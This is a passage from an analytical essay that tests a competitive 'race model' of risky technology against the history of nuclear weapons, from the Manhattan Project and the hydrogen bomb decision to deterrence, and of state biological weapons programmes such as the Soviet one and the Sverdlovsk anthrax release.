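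Castle Bravo is a fair warning about confidence in general, but it is weaker evidence about ignition. The Castle Bravo team was trying to predict the yield accurately and left out a reaction that mattered. LA-602 calculated an upper limit, so it deliberately overestimated the known reactions. Bethe meant that ignition was physically impossible, while Polborn's 1% measures how sure an outsider should have been before anyone had checked the physicists' work.

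### What safety was there to skimp on?

Armstrong doubted that the race model fitted nuclear weapons, partly because he couldn't see what safety the competitors might have given up. The answer is different for each of two kinds of risk.

Ignition would have harmed everyone. The only precautions were to check the calculation and to cancel the test if the answer was bad. Ord credits the scientists for checking at all, since some teams would have dismissed the idea. But wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and the scientists had a motive to find the bomb safe. Ord suggests that the project could have appointed a "red team" to make the strongest case for stopping, and a second group to work on the problem independently.

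Neither measure would have needed more than a few physicists, so skipping them can't have saved much time. Further checking also wouldn't have made the bomb any safer, because the laws of physics determined whether ignition could happen. In the race model, by contrast, a team can raise its safety level from 0.5 to 0.6 if it accepts a delay.

Accidents in reactors and laboratories were a local risk, and accepting more of that risk could save time. In December 1942 Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago, in the middle of a large city. Handling bomb material was also dangerous. If too much of it comes together by mistake, it starts a chain reaction and gives off a burst of radiation, which is called a criticality accident. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after such accidents in August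 1945 and May 1946. Germany had already been defeated by then, so a race with Germany can't explain these accidents.

A reactor accident in Chicago would not have harmed Germany and might have helped it. It would also have been less bad for the Americans than losing the war. Suppose they valued victory at +10, defeat at −10 and a serious accident at 0. Their enmity would then be the gap between victory and defeat (20) divided by the gap between victory and an accident (10), or 2. The race model doesn't allow enmity to exceed 1, because it assumes that nothing is worse than a disaster. Armstrong's doubt is therefore largely justified. The wartime race had both a shared disaster and time-saving shortcuts, but the shortcuts did not cause the disaster.

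The Americans gained most of their speed from money, which let the Manhattan Project pursue several approaches at once. It worked on both a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb, tried several ways to produce the uranium, and finished the first bomb of each kind within three days of each other.

Germany's scientists mismeasured the properties of graphite, concluded that they couldn't use it in a reactor, and never found the error. They relied on heavy water instead, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged their only supply. Germany fell behind for these reasons, not because of caution. In the race model's terms, the capability range (μ) was large, so a team could gain little by being reckless.

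In the race model, rivals can also reduce the danger by merging their projects. Britain and the United States effectively merged theirs, but they did so to go faster. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the Americans would have finished the bomb during the war without British help. A merger between allies removes a competitor, but it also strengthens the remaining team and does not reassure their common enemy.

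### Was Germany racing?

The Allies had good reasons to fear a German bomb in 1939. A German had discovered fission, and Germany had a secret project and some of the world's best physicists. But the German government decided against a full-scale programme in June 1942, before most of the American spending, so the Manhattan Project was no longer in a race with Germany for the rest of the war.

Belfield concludes that the Manhattan Project did nothing to stop Hitler from using a bomb, and that its main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. He argues that the United States would have found such an expensive programme harder to justify in peacetime, and that the Soviet Union caught up in four years only because its spies had obtained so much from the Americans. The figure of a decade is a guess, because we can't test what would have happened without the project. Rhodes,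 in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Richard Rhodes' Interview* (2013), considers the bomb's creation inevitable, which is compatible with Belfield's view that the project affected when it arrived.

Belfield and Ord seem to disagree about whether there was a race. Belfield says that neither Germany, Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious nuclear programme during the war, while Ord counts all three as having attempted a bomb. They disagree mainly about scale. By Ord's account, Germany reached a moderate level of political commitment in 1939. Japan's programme grew to about 100 researchers, and the Soviet one had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed one in every thousand Americans.

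Whether the fear was reasonable depends on the date. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to join, given what they knew at the time. A modest German project in 1939 could have become a large one, as the American project did after 1941. This defence no longer held by late 1944, because evidence had reached Los Alamos that the Germans had abandoned their project. The Alsos Mission, an Allied intelligence team that investigated German nuclear research, later captured the leading German physicists.

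Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos from Britain, heard the news from a British colleague. He later recalled that his whole purpose for being there had disappeared, and he asked to leave. He was the only scientist to resign for this reason. Officials threatened him with deportation to keep him from explaining why he had left, in case others followed.

The work continued partly because the bombs now had another target, Japan, and the project's leaders wanted them ready before the war ended. The scientists had also put years into the project, and secrecy made it hard for those with doubts to find one another. In July 1945, about 70 scientists signed a petition in which Szilard recalled that the project's original purpose had been defence against Germany and asked the United States to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender. The Secretary of State, James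 Byrnes, prevented it from reaching President Truman. Einstein later called his own part in starting the project the greatest mistake of his life.

The race model can explain the beginning of the American bomb project, when the Americans wrongly believed they had a close rival, better than it can explain the end. In the public-information version, a team with a lead as large as the Americans had can take every safety precaution and still win. But the model doesn't explain why a team would keep hurrying after learning that it had no rival.

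### The five questions

1. **How much did the winner gain over the loser?** The competitors thought the first bomb could decide the war, so each had strong reasons to fear the other's success. Enmity was nevertheless very low for anyone who compared a German victory with the end of all life, and above 1 for anyone who compared it with a laboratory accident. The American monopoly lasted only until 1949, so the prize was also more temporary than the model assumes.

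2. **Would a disaster have harmed all the competitors alike?** Ignition would have killed everyone, which is as complete a shared loss as the model could ask for. Accidents in reactors and laboratories would have harmed the team that caused them and the people living nearby.

3. **Did cutting safety buy speed?** It could save time in reactor and laboratory work, but almost none in the case of ignition. Money, skill and avoiding scientific mistakes made far more difference to who finished first.

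4. **Could only the winner cause the disaster?** Any team that exploded a bomb could have ignited the atmosphere, including one that came second. But the teams' risks were not independent. If the first bomb didn't ignite the air, a second bomb of similar power wouldn't either, so extra competitors added little to the total risk. Every laboratory did add its own risk of a local accident.

5. **How would everyone have fared if nobody had built the bomb?** The Allies defeated Germany without it, so they would have lost little in Europe. They would have had to end the war with Japan by other means. The difficulty in 1942 was that neither side could have checked whether the other was keeping to an agreement, and the Americans didn't know that Germany had already decided not to build one.

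## Nuclear weapons after 1945

The period from 1945 to 1949 is a test of Armstrong's remark that coming second in a nuclear arms race is "not so bad". The United States had atomic bombs and its main rival, the Soviet Union, had none. If the first country to get the bomb won everything, the Americans should have been able to dictate terms to the Soviet Union during those four years.

### The American monopoly

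The American nuclear monopoly may have made Stalin more careful, but it didn't let the United States rule the world. In 1948 Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia with the Red Army close by, and the Soviet Union blockaded the land routes to West Berlin to force the Western allies out. In 1949 Communist forces won the Chinese civil war. The physicist Herbert York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, recalls that most people in the West saw these events as the rise of a single hostile alliance across Eurasia.

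One reason is that the arsenal was small. The United States had only a handful of bombs at first and perhaps 200 by the end of 1949. The bombs were heavy, and only specially modified bombers based within range of their targets could deliver them. This force could have destroyed many Soviet cities, but it probably couldn't have stopped the Red Army from overrunning Western Europe. According to York, many people thought the bomb made up for the West's smaller armies.

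American leaders also had political reasons for restraint. The public wanted its soldiers home, and an unprovoked attack on a recent ally would have been very hard to justify. President Truman kept the bombs in the custody of a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, rather than the armed forces.

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly under the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations. York credits Oppenheimer and the physicist Isidor Rabi with originating the plan. An international agency would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could have vetoed its own punishment for cheating. The United States would have surrendered its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first and objected to losing its veto, and the two governments never agreed.

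In the race model's terms, the Baruch Plan would have merged the teams. But it would have required the Soviet Union, which was behind, to stop work while the United States still had its bombs. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would have been further behind than before.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. York notes that most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years, but most officials were still surprised.

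The test also made international control harder. In a letter about the United Nations plan, the State Department asked how certain anyone could be that countries had handed over all their nuclear fuel. Only American stocks were in question when only the United States had made bombs, but now each side would have to trust the other's account of what it had already produced. Henry Smyth, a physicist on the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in its *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949) that the Soviet success had made the Baruch Plan "outmoded".

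A short monopoly greatly reduces enmity (e). Suppose a government considers a rival's permanent monopoly 90% as bad as a disaster, so e = 0.9. If it plans forty years ahead, expects the monopoly to last four years, and won't mind the rival's bomb once it has its own, its enmity falls to a tenth of that, 0.09. With two teams, μ = 1 and no information about capabilities, this reduces the risk of disaster from 44% to zero.

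### If another country had held the monopoly

This calculation assumes that the first country to get the bomb lets the second one catch up. The United States could have threatened to bomb Soviet nuclear plants before they produced anything, but chose not to. A more aggressive government might have made that threat and turned a four-year lead into a permanent one.

The events of 1945 to 1949 are evidence of how one democracy behaved with a small arsenal after an exhausting war. They provide little evidence of what Nazi Germany would have done with the same weapons, so the question about Hitler in the LessWrong thread is hard to dismiss.

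The United States did use its nuclear monopoly once, against Japan in August 1945, when it destroyed much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Japan had a small bomb project of its own, but it was still at war with the United States when the Americans finished first. The Soviet Union could tolerate coming second partly because it was at peace with the United States.

### The decision on the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test started a secret argument in Washington. Edward Teller and others wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. An atomic bomb would heat deuterium until its nuclei fused. Deuterium was cheap, and designers could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more. Advisers expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs.

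The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October 1949. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but none of them would endorse such an effort. In the same report they supported other work on nuclear weapons, asking for faster work on atomic bombs for the battlefield and a study of how to produce more bomb material.

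Six of the eight wanted an unconditional promise not to build the Super. They feared that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and hoped that an American refusal would set an example. The other two, Fermi and Rabi, called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to invite other countries to join in a pledge. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because the United States would very probably detect another country's test.

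The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission were divided over whether to build the Super, a hydrogen bomb. They agreed that the Soviet Union could probably build one about as quickly as the United States could, and that the fallout from perhaps ten of them might dangerously pollute the atmosphere. Three opposed building it, including Smyth, who argued that a refusal would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about arms control and to build the weapon if that failed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed forces, wanted to find out whether it would work.

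| Adviser | Recommendation | If only the Soviet Union had the Super |
|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee, six members | Never build it | Atomic bombs could retaliate about as well |
| Fermi and Rabi | Renounce it and invite others to do the same | Atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate |
| Lilienthal (the commission's chairman), Pike and Smyth | Don't build it now, and say so publicly | Lilienthal and Smyth saw little military benefit in matching it |
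| Dean and Strauss | Try secret talks, then build it | Dean thought it would alarm Western Europe |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Find out whether it works | "Intolerable" |

Both sides of the debate knew that the Soviet Union might go ahead whatever the Americans did. They disagreed mainly about how much that would matter. Let B be the loss to the United States if both countries have the Super, and L the loss if only the Soviet Union has it. The other outcomes count as no loss. Suppose the Soviet Union will certainly build the weapon if the United States does, and will build it with probability q if the United States refuses. The expected loss is then B from building and qL from refusing, so refusing is better if q is below B/L.

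The six scientists thought atomic bombs were an adequate answer to the Super, which makes L about equal to B. Refusing is then the better choice if there is any chance that the Soviet Union will hold back. The Joint Chiefs thought L was far larger. If L is ten times B, refusing is the better choice only if the Soviet Union is less than 10% likely to build the weapon. The Joint Chiefs believed an American refusal would not stop others.

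On 31 January 1950, Truman announced in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950) that work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, would continue until there was "a satisfactory plan for international control". Two days later, a reporter asked about a senator's proposal that the United States offer to suspend the project as soon as the Soviet Union accepted adequate control. Truman declined to comment on the proposal but said his government had constantly urged international control, according to the American Presidency Project's transcript.

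### Could the United States have refused?

An American refusal to build the hydrogen bomb would have come too late to keep the Soviet Union from starting work on one. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* reports that the physicist Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Andrei Sakharov, joined a Soviet study of the weapon in June 1948. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Soviet leaders had just received a detailed report from their spy Klaus Fuchs and took it as proof of an intensive American effort. But as York writes, American work on the Super had never had a very high priority. The Soviet leaders, like the founders of the Manhattan Project, sped up because they overestimated a rival.

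A refusal might still have slowed the Soviet programme. The first large American hydrogen device, Mike, exploded in November 1952 with the force of 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons). The Soviet Union tested a much smaller device with some fusion fuel in August 1953, and its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. York thinks Mike showed Soviet scientists that a better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues to that design. He estimates that without Mike, they would probably not have tested a true hydrogen bomb until 1957 or 1958.

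York also considers a worse case, in which the Americans refuse and the Soviet Union still builds a hydrogen bomb in 1955. He expects the United States would have detected the 1953 test, started a crash programme and had its own hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would hardly have mattered, because it takes years to turn a prototype into a large stock of weapons. The United States would also have had a large stock of atomic bombs, including a few very powerful ones of 500 kilotons.

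York concludes that refusing would have been a reasonable gamble. He puts the chance of preventing the hydrogen bomb altogether at much less than even, but thinks the benefit would have justified a small risk. His dates are educated guesses, and Truman did not have the benefit of hindsight. The argument also depends on the United States being able to detect a rival's test, catch up quickly and retaliate in the meantime. For a country without those advantages, L would be much larger and refusing would be much more dangerous.

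### Deterrence

Deterrence is restraint caused by the threat of retaliation. A government has little reason to launch a nuclear attack if it expects to lose its own cities in return. For this to work, enough of the defender's weapons must survive a surprise attack, which is why nuclear powers put missiles in submarines and underground silos. The defender can have fewer weapons than the attacker, as long as it has enough to make the attack a disaster for both.

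Coming second can therefore be tolerable, because a country's position improves greatly once it has a nuclear force that can survive an attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection mainly about AI, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with huge economic and military advantages could not safely invade a major nuclear-armed rival. Armstrong's remark is true of a country that does come second, but much less true of one that never gets the bomb or that a rival attacks before its bomb is ready.

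Deterrence also means that a nuclear arms race can end. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) says that a country's first working bomb transforms its position, but an almost finished one is worth little. Once a country can destroy its enemy even after being attacked, more warheads add little to its security. The superpowers still kept building until the world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. Each worried that the other might find a way to destroy most of its weapons in a single strike, and a larger arsenal can also bring status (Stafford and Trager, 2022).

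In the race model, the danger ends once the winner has built the technology safely, but nuclear weapons stay dangerous for as long as anybody has them. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of at least one over 50 years is about 39%, however carefully the scientists built the first bomb.

### Safety precautions after 1945

Armstrong also doubted that competitors in a nuclear race had any safety to skimp on. After 1945 they did, in the form of precautions against an accidental or unauthorised launch. A government wants its weapons to fire whenever it gives the order and never otherwise, and a measure that helps with one of these aims often interferes with the other. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, give three examples of this safety-performance tradeoff:

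- **Launch authority.** President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded and they couldn't reach him. This made a quick response more likely, but he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start an unintended war. He also kept the arrangement secret, so it can't have been meant to deter the Soviet Union.

- **High alert.** Missiles that can leave within minutes are harder to destroy on the ground. But their owner then has only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. In November 1979, American computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked other sensors and found no missiles.

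- **Locks on warheads.** A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from using a warhead without a secret code. It protects against a thief or a rogue officer, but it could also stop a loyal commander from retaliating if an attack had cut off communications with the leaders who held the code.

These cases fit the race model better than the wartime project did. A government accepts a higher risk of nuclear war, which would ruin both sides, to gain an advantage over its rival. But the advantage is readiness to fight, whereas in the model it is finishing first. The choice is also never final, because a government can add locks or take missiles off alert long after building the weapons.

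Stafford and colleagues find that better safety technology can increase the overall risk, because it encourages states to deploy more dangerous versions of a weapon. They call this risk compensation. If a new lock halves the chance that any one warhead causes an accident, but a government responds by stationing three times as many warheads near a border, the total risk rises by about half. Their model also suggests that once a technology is safe enough, any further improvement lowers the risk.

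### Castle Bravo

Testing was dangerous too, partly because scientists could not reliably predict how a new design would behave. The best-known failure is Castle Bravo, which the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The United States had already tested a hydrogen bomb, Mike, sixteen months earlier, although Castle Bravo is sometimes mistaken for the first. The Atomic Energy Commission's official history quotes a memorandum in which Dean, by then its chairman, described Mike to Eisenhower as "the first full-scale thermonuclear device".

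York gives Bravo's yield as 15 megatons, which matches Ord's account of a bomb three times as powerful as expected if the prediction was 5 megatons. Some accounts put the prediction at 6 megatons, which would make the bomb two and a half times as powerful as expected. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee had warned that theoretical work would leave considerable doubt about how a hydrogen bomb would behave, and that only a full test could show whether a design worked.

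Fallout from Bravo reached inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. The model assumes a shared loss, but these victims had no part in the race. The scientists also didn't know what risk they were taking, whereas a team in the model chooses its risk exactly. It is less clear that competition caused the error, because a slower programme might have made the same mistake about lithium.

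### Would both sides have been better off without the bomb?

A commenter in the 2017 thread thought that forgoing nuclear weapons would only save both sides money. This was roughly right about the balance of power, since both superpowers acquired hydrogen bombs within about three years of each other and neither gained a lasting advantage from them.

But two equally armed rivals, unlike two unarmed ones, also live with the risk of a nuclear war, which could do far more harm than the spending on weapons did. On this point the commenter understated the case for staying out of the race.

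Nuclear deterrence, however, may have prevented a third world war fought with conventional arms. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 20 times as many people as a conventional one, and any major war between nuclear powers would become nuclear. The weapons then save lives on average only if they make a major war less than a twentieth as likely. Nobody knows whether they reduce the risk that much. No such war has happened since 1945, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because even if the risk were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would be about 45%.

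An agreement not to build nuclear weapons is also hard to maintain. When neither side has the bomb, the first to build it gains far more than a nuclear-armed state gains by adding a warhead to its arsenal. Each side therefore has a strong reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating.

Stafford and Trager report that about 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. They partly credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries promise not to pursue the bomb and receive help with civilian nuclear energy in return. Some countries also rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Going without nuclear weapons is riskier for a country with a hostile neighbour and no such ally. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia later invaded it.

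### The five questions

1. **How much does the winner gain over the loser?** The American lead of 1945 to 1949 was worth much less than world rule, and deterrence makes a permanent lead unlikely once the second country has a secure arsenal. The loser's position is far worse if the winner is willing to attack during its monopoly.

2. **Does a disaster harm all the competitors alike?** A full nuclear war would ruin both sides and kill many people in neutral countries. A test or a weapons accident mostly harms those nearby, who may have nothing to do with the competition.

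3. **Does cutting safety buy speed?** It mainly buys readiness. Delegated authority, high alert and warheads without locks all make a country faster to respond in a war, at the price of a higher risk of starting one by mistake.

4. **Can only the winner cause the disaster?** Any country with nuclear weapons can start a nuclear war, and each additional one brings its own risk of accidents and false warnings. The danger also continues for as long as the weapons exist.

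5. **How does everyone fare if nobody builds the technology?** They save the cost of the weapons and avoid the risk of nuclear war, but they lose whatever protection deterrence gives against conventional war. The General Advisory Committee saw no civilian use for the hydrogen bomb, so a ban on it that everyone obeyed would have sacrificed no peaceful benefits.

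## State biological weapons programmes

Biological weapons use living organisms, or poisons derived from them, to harm people, animals or crops. Their history includes a case that the race model leaves out, in which one team drops out while its rival carries on. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons while the Soviet Union was still working on them, and he did so without a plan for international control. President Truman had refused to give up the hydrogen bomb without such a plan.

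### Did states race for biological weapons?

Fear of a rival played some part in the early programmes. During the Second World War the Allies prepared biological weapons so that they could retaliate if Germany used them. They overestimated the Germans, as they did with the atomic bomb. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, *Frontiers in Political Science*, October 2025) notes that Hitler had forbidden offensive work on biological weapons, although the SS defied him. The Allies seem to have missed the extent of the programme in Japan, which used biological weapons against China and is the only country to have used them on a large scale.

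Cross and Carus doubt that fear was the main cause of the American programme. The American government had only poorly sourced reports of German work, and in their view it used the reports to justify its programme. Leading scientific advisers already saw biological weapons as a possible new form of warfare. The Soviet programme probably didn't begin as a response to another country's. It dates from 1928, when no other country except possibly France had one, according to slides from CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland.

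About two dozen countries have had a biological weapons programme since 1900. The number of programmes running at once peaked in the late 1970s at no more than ten. Most programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never produced an effective weapon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have developed the means to spread disease on a large scale.

A race also needs a finish that the competitors can recognise. The first atomic explosion was one, but Cross and Carus point out that there is no clear way to compare two biological weapons programmes. Governments keep the work secret, and it looks much like civilian research. Large programmes tended to rely on factories that could start production in wartime, so a rival had no stockpile to count. A government trying to match its rival wouldn't have known when it had succeeded.

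### The American withdrawal

In 1946 two of Truman's advisers told him that the United States must be prepared to wage "atomic and biological warfare if necessary", according to CISSM. Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, after the first thorough review in more than 15 years. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), he said that they "may produce global epidemics and impair the health of future generations". The United States would dispose of its stocks and limit its biological research to defensive measures such as immunisation.

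Nixon gave up biological weapons without setting conditions for the Soviet Union. He said that this would not leave the country open to surprise by an enemy that ignored such restraints, because American intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes. The United States also kept its nuclear weapons. Cross and Carus report that Britain, France and the United States all abandoned biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones for deterrence.

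A government might give up biological weapons without a promise from its rival. Suppose that keeping them does 3 units of harm, counting money, accidents and the danger to its own people. They add 1 unit to its security if the rival has none and 2 units if the rival has them. Giving them up is then better by 2 units in the first case and 1 unit in the second, so the government should give them up whatever its rival does.

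The Joint Chiefs of Staff had thought it intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have a hydrogen bomb. But Nixon could give up biological weapons without trusting the Soviet Union, because they were less useful than the hydrogen bomb.

### A treaty without inspections

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons earlier in 1969. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) explains that the two countries removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspections. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological weapons, and it was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction.

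When the Soviet Union ratified the convention, it declared that it had no biological weapons. But its leaders had approved a large expansion of their programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes that decision as "essentially the opposite" of Nixon's. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people at 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

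Western intelligence agencies learned the full size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Cross and Carus quote a former director of the US National Intelligence Council who considered this late discovery the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

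York's case for refusing the hydrogen bomb depended on detecting a Soviet test. Biological weapons offered no such warning, so by York's reasoning giving them up was riskier than refusing the hydrogen bomb. Yet the United States went about two decades without them while the Soviet Union had them, didn't realise how far behind it was, and came to no apparent harm. This is good evidence that the weapons were of little use in peacetime, but it can't show what would have happened in a war.

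Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to end its biological weapons programme. According to Leitenberg, Politburo documents prove that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme, but Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and Russia agreed to let foreign inspectors into its military laboratories, but negotiations over access collapsed in 1996. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. The US government reported in April 2025 that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes.

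### What Soviet officials believed

Soviet scientists at military institutes knew about the Biological Weapons Convention. According to CISSM, their superiors told them, "US is doing it; your job is to defend the Motherland." Scientists at Biopreparat later said that nobody had told them about it. KGB officers occasionally briefed them on the American threat but never presented evidence. In 1990 a senior official, Lev Zaikov, made the same claim about the United States in a memorandum to Gorbachev.

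The American government had spread this story itself. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. A few months later, the Soviet leadership approved the expansion of its own biological weapons programme.

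It is unclear whether the deception had any effect. Leitenberg and Zilinskas published a history of the Soviet programme in 2012, and Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their suggestion that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. In 2014 Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty.

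He also notes that Central Committee documents never mention it, but these date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. CISSM adds stronger evidence: none of the surviving accounts of the 1971 decision mentions the deception, and no informant had heard of it.

CISSM suggests other motives. In 1971 several leading scientists, who mainly wanted money for their field, told the Central Committee that molecular genetics could produce advances in biological weapons that older methods had not. The American withdrawal also gave the Soviet Union a chance to gain an advantage that the United States would not match. In 1949 most of the General Advisory Committee had hoped that an American refusal to build the hydrogen bomb would set an example, but the American refusal of biological weapons may have made the Soviet Union keener to develop them.

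The race model can be extended to show how strongly a government must suspect a hidden rival before it cuts safety. Take two possible teams that know nothing about their capabilities, and suppose each thinks that the other is competing with probability p. A small cut in safety helps only if the rival exists, so its benefit falls from es/μ to p × es/μ for each unit of safety given up. The cost rises from 1/2 to 1 − p/2, because the team is now more likely to win without the cut. At the equilibrium the two are equal, which gives

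s = μ(2 − p)/(2pe), with a ceiling of 1.

With μ = 1 and enmity at its maximum (e = 1), both teams choose full safety unless p, the probability they assign to having a rival, is above two-thirds. At p = 0.9, they choose a safety level of 0.61. A vague suspicion that a rival programme exists is therefore not enough to start a reckless race.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military biological facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and spread through a residential area. Emery-Xu and colleagues mistakenly date the outbreak to April 1982. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* and the main scientific investigation, which Matthew Meselson and colleagues published in *Science* in 1994, both date it to 1979. The number of deaths is less certain because Soviet officials covered up the accident.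 The Bangor Daily News reports at least 68, while Emery-Xu and colleagues report over 100.

Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person. Meselson and colleagues found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the facility. The release was a disaster for those people and their families, but it did not harm the United States, so it was not a shared loss. The Soviet programme continued for more than a decade afterwards.

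A contagious agent could cause a shared loss. One infected worker might carry it out of a laboratory, and once it was spreading between countries, it would threaten them all, whichever government had been careless. An influenza epidemic in 1977 may have started with a laboratory accident. The Soviet programme worked on both smallpox, which is contagious, and anthrax, which generally does not spread between people, so a single programme could cause either a shared disaster or a local one.

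The two kinds of accident imply very different levels of enmity. A government that values its own success at 10 and a rival's at 9 gains little by beating that rival.

- **Local accident.** If the government can hide an accident in a provincial city, it may value that outcome at 9.5. Its enmity is then 1 divided by 0.5, or 2, which is above the model's limit, as it was for reactor accidents in the wartime race.
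- **Epidemic.** If the accident could start an epidemic that reached the government's own leaders and armed forces, it might value that outcome at −90. Its enmity is then 1 divided by 100, or 0.01. With two teams, μ = 1 and no information about capabilities, both would choose full safety.

A small prize therefore makes a government careful only if the government itself has much to lose.

Competition with the United States can't have forced the Soviet Union to take the risk at Sverdlovsk, since the Americans had given up their biological weapons programme ten years earlier. But imagined competition might have contributed. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists said the possibility that the United States would catch up had encouraged them to favour performance over safety. Secrecy and ordinary negligence could also cause such an accident, even without a rival.

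### Why the prize was small

Biological weapons may infect the side that uses them. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention this as one possible reason countries have rarely used them, even though the Biological Weapons Convention is weak. An epidemic is also hard to aim, because it can spread to neutral countries and allies as easily as to enemies. Cross and Carus think this lack of military value explains the small number of programmes better than any moral taboo does. In their view, countries readily sign treaties against weapons they consider nearly useless.

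A weapon can be valuable even if it is rarely used. Nuclear weapons deter attacks, although no country has used them in war since 1945. But deterrence works only if the enemy knows about the weapon, and a country that violates the Biological Weapons Convention has to hide its weapons. Cross and Carus therefore consider biological weapons ineffective as a strategic deterrent.

The Soviet arsenal illustrates how little biological weapons added to a nuclear force. The Bangor Daily News describes a Soviet plan to follow a nuclear attack on American cities with waves of plague to kill the survivors, but Leitenberg's account casts doubt on this. He found no evidence of a biological warhead for long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union's other delivery systems could reach no part of the continental United States except Alaska. The targets would have been in Europe or China. Historians still don't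 know what the Soviet military intended to do with the weapons, and Cross and Carus question whether it ever had a plan for using them in battle.

Cross and Carus say that studies of how biological weapons spread do not support the idea that countries acquire them as a substitute while working towards a nuclear arsenal, although people sometimes call them the poor man's nuclear bomb. They see more use for biological weapons in assassination, sabotage and attacks on crops or livestock, where the attacker can deny responsibility. But the first country to develop such a capability can't prevent a second from doing the same, so being first brings little reward.

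### Could advances in biology make them more attractive?

New methods may make biological weapons easier to develop and more effective. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the cost of reading genomes has been halving in less than two years, and that synthetic biology aims to reduce the hands-on expertise the work requires. If a government thought it could control who fell ill, it would lose a strong reason for restraint. Peaceful and military research also look alike, so a rival might mistake peaceful research for a weapons programme and start its own in response.

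Cross and Carus nevertheless judge a biological arms race "highly unlikely". They argue that there are historically few state programmes despite enormous progress in biology. For a decade, Russia has accused the United States of running such programmes, but there is no evidence that this has led any country to start one. A useful weapon still requires money, facilities, testing and an experienced organisation. Cross and Carus add that COVID-19 probably made a deliberate epidemic less appealing, because governments saw how unpredictable epidemics can be.

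The low number of known programmes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the count could miss the start of a race. Cross and Carus themselves say that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect secret programmes, especially small ones. These agencies also badly underestimated the largest programme in history.

The Soviet expansion is also a counterexample to part of Cross and Carus's argument, because advances in genetics helped persuade the Soviet government to enlarge its programme. They stress bureaucratic causes, and could reply that the scientists' campaign for funding was one. Both explanations can be true, since the scientists needed a new technology to promote.

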